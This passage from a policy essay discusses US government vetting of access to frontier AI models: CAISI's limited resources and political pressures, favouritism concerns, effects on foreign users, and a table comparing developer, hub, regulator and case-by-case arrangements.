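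A government can know secrets and still not be competent to judge AI. CAISI had about 30 staff and less than $15 million a year, while its British counterpart had three times the staff and a much larger budget. In May the White House made CAISI delete an announcement about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and later told it to stop communicating with the public. Gizmodo reported in June that it was unclear whether CAISI could still publish its findings. Senior officials also disagreed about who was in charge. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency.

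Officials may also favour their political friends. The German news site heise online reported that most of the participating companies had donated directly or indirectly to Trump (*Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*). This doesn't show that donations influenced who got access, but outsiders can't rule it out because the criteria are secret. In November the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The story raised concerns about the centre's independence.

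The Congressional Research Service adds that a voluntary review can miss dangerous models if major developers decline to join or the criteria are too narrow. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

Most of these objections concern how the US government carried out vetting, and it could meet many of them by publishing its criteria, hiring more technical staff and creating an appeal process. Favouritism would be harder to prevent because, even with published rules, officials would have to judge whether an applicant was trustworthy, and those judgments leave room for bias.

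### Users in other countries

Foreign users fare worst when a single government decides, because they can't vote for it. In July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models, and that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. Some foreign access remained, since Fable 5 was available again by then and Anthropic was still extending Glasswing abroad.

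While the June restrictions were in force, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so it could collect information about users' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. That information might let the company obey another order like the one in June without cutting off Americans. It could also make such an order more tempting to issue, because fewer American voters and businesses would complain.

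RUSI expects restrictions of this kind to push other countries towards building their own models or relying on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. A group of British companies has already announced plans for a "fully sovereign" model. David Sacks raised a similar worry when Kimi K3 came out in July, writing that other countries would not follow American rules if the United States slowed itself down, according to The Next Web.

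The EU's powers don't solve this problem, because the Commission can keep an American model out of Europe but can't make the United States allow one to be offered there.

### Comparing the arrangements

| | Developer alone | Independent hub | Regulator with published rules | Government case by case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Knows the model well, but not national threats | Could be high, but untested | Depends on staff and budget | Has classified knowledge, but US technical staff are few |
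| Accountability | Mainly to its owners | To whoever appoints and funds it | To lawmakers and courts | To voters, who can't see the criteria |
| Appeal | Only if the company allows it | Could be the same for every model | Through the courts, though slowly | Very little against an informal request |
| Resistance to political favour | Weak when a company negotiates alone | Good if several sources fund it | Better, because outsiders can compare decisions with the rules | Weak |
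| Foreign users | Often served, but subject to company bans | Equal only if several countries run it | Some protection within the regulator's territory | Depend on a government they can't vote for |

Published rules are the best option for accountability and appeals, but a regulator would struggle to vet thousands of applicants. It could share the work with developers, as regulators do with alcohol sellers. A law could specify which model abilities need vetting and what evidence applicants must provide, and developers could check the applicants. An independent body could hear appeals from people anywhere in the world. The government would still need an emergency power to stop a release, but it could be required to give written reasons and let a court review them.

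RUSI acknowledges that standards take a long time to write and suggests publishing minimum criteria first and adding detail later. Appeals would have to be quick as well. If a hospital's appeal for access to a restricted model took six months, a free model with similar abilities might be available by the time the hospital won.
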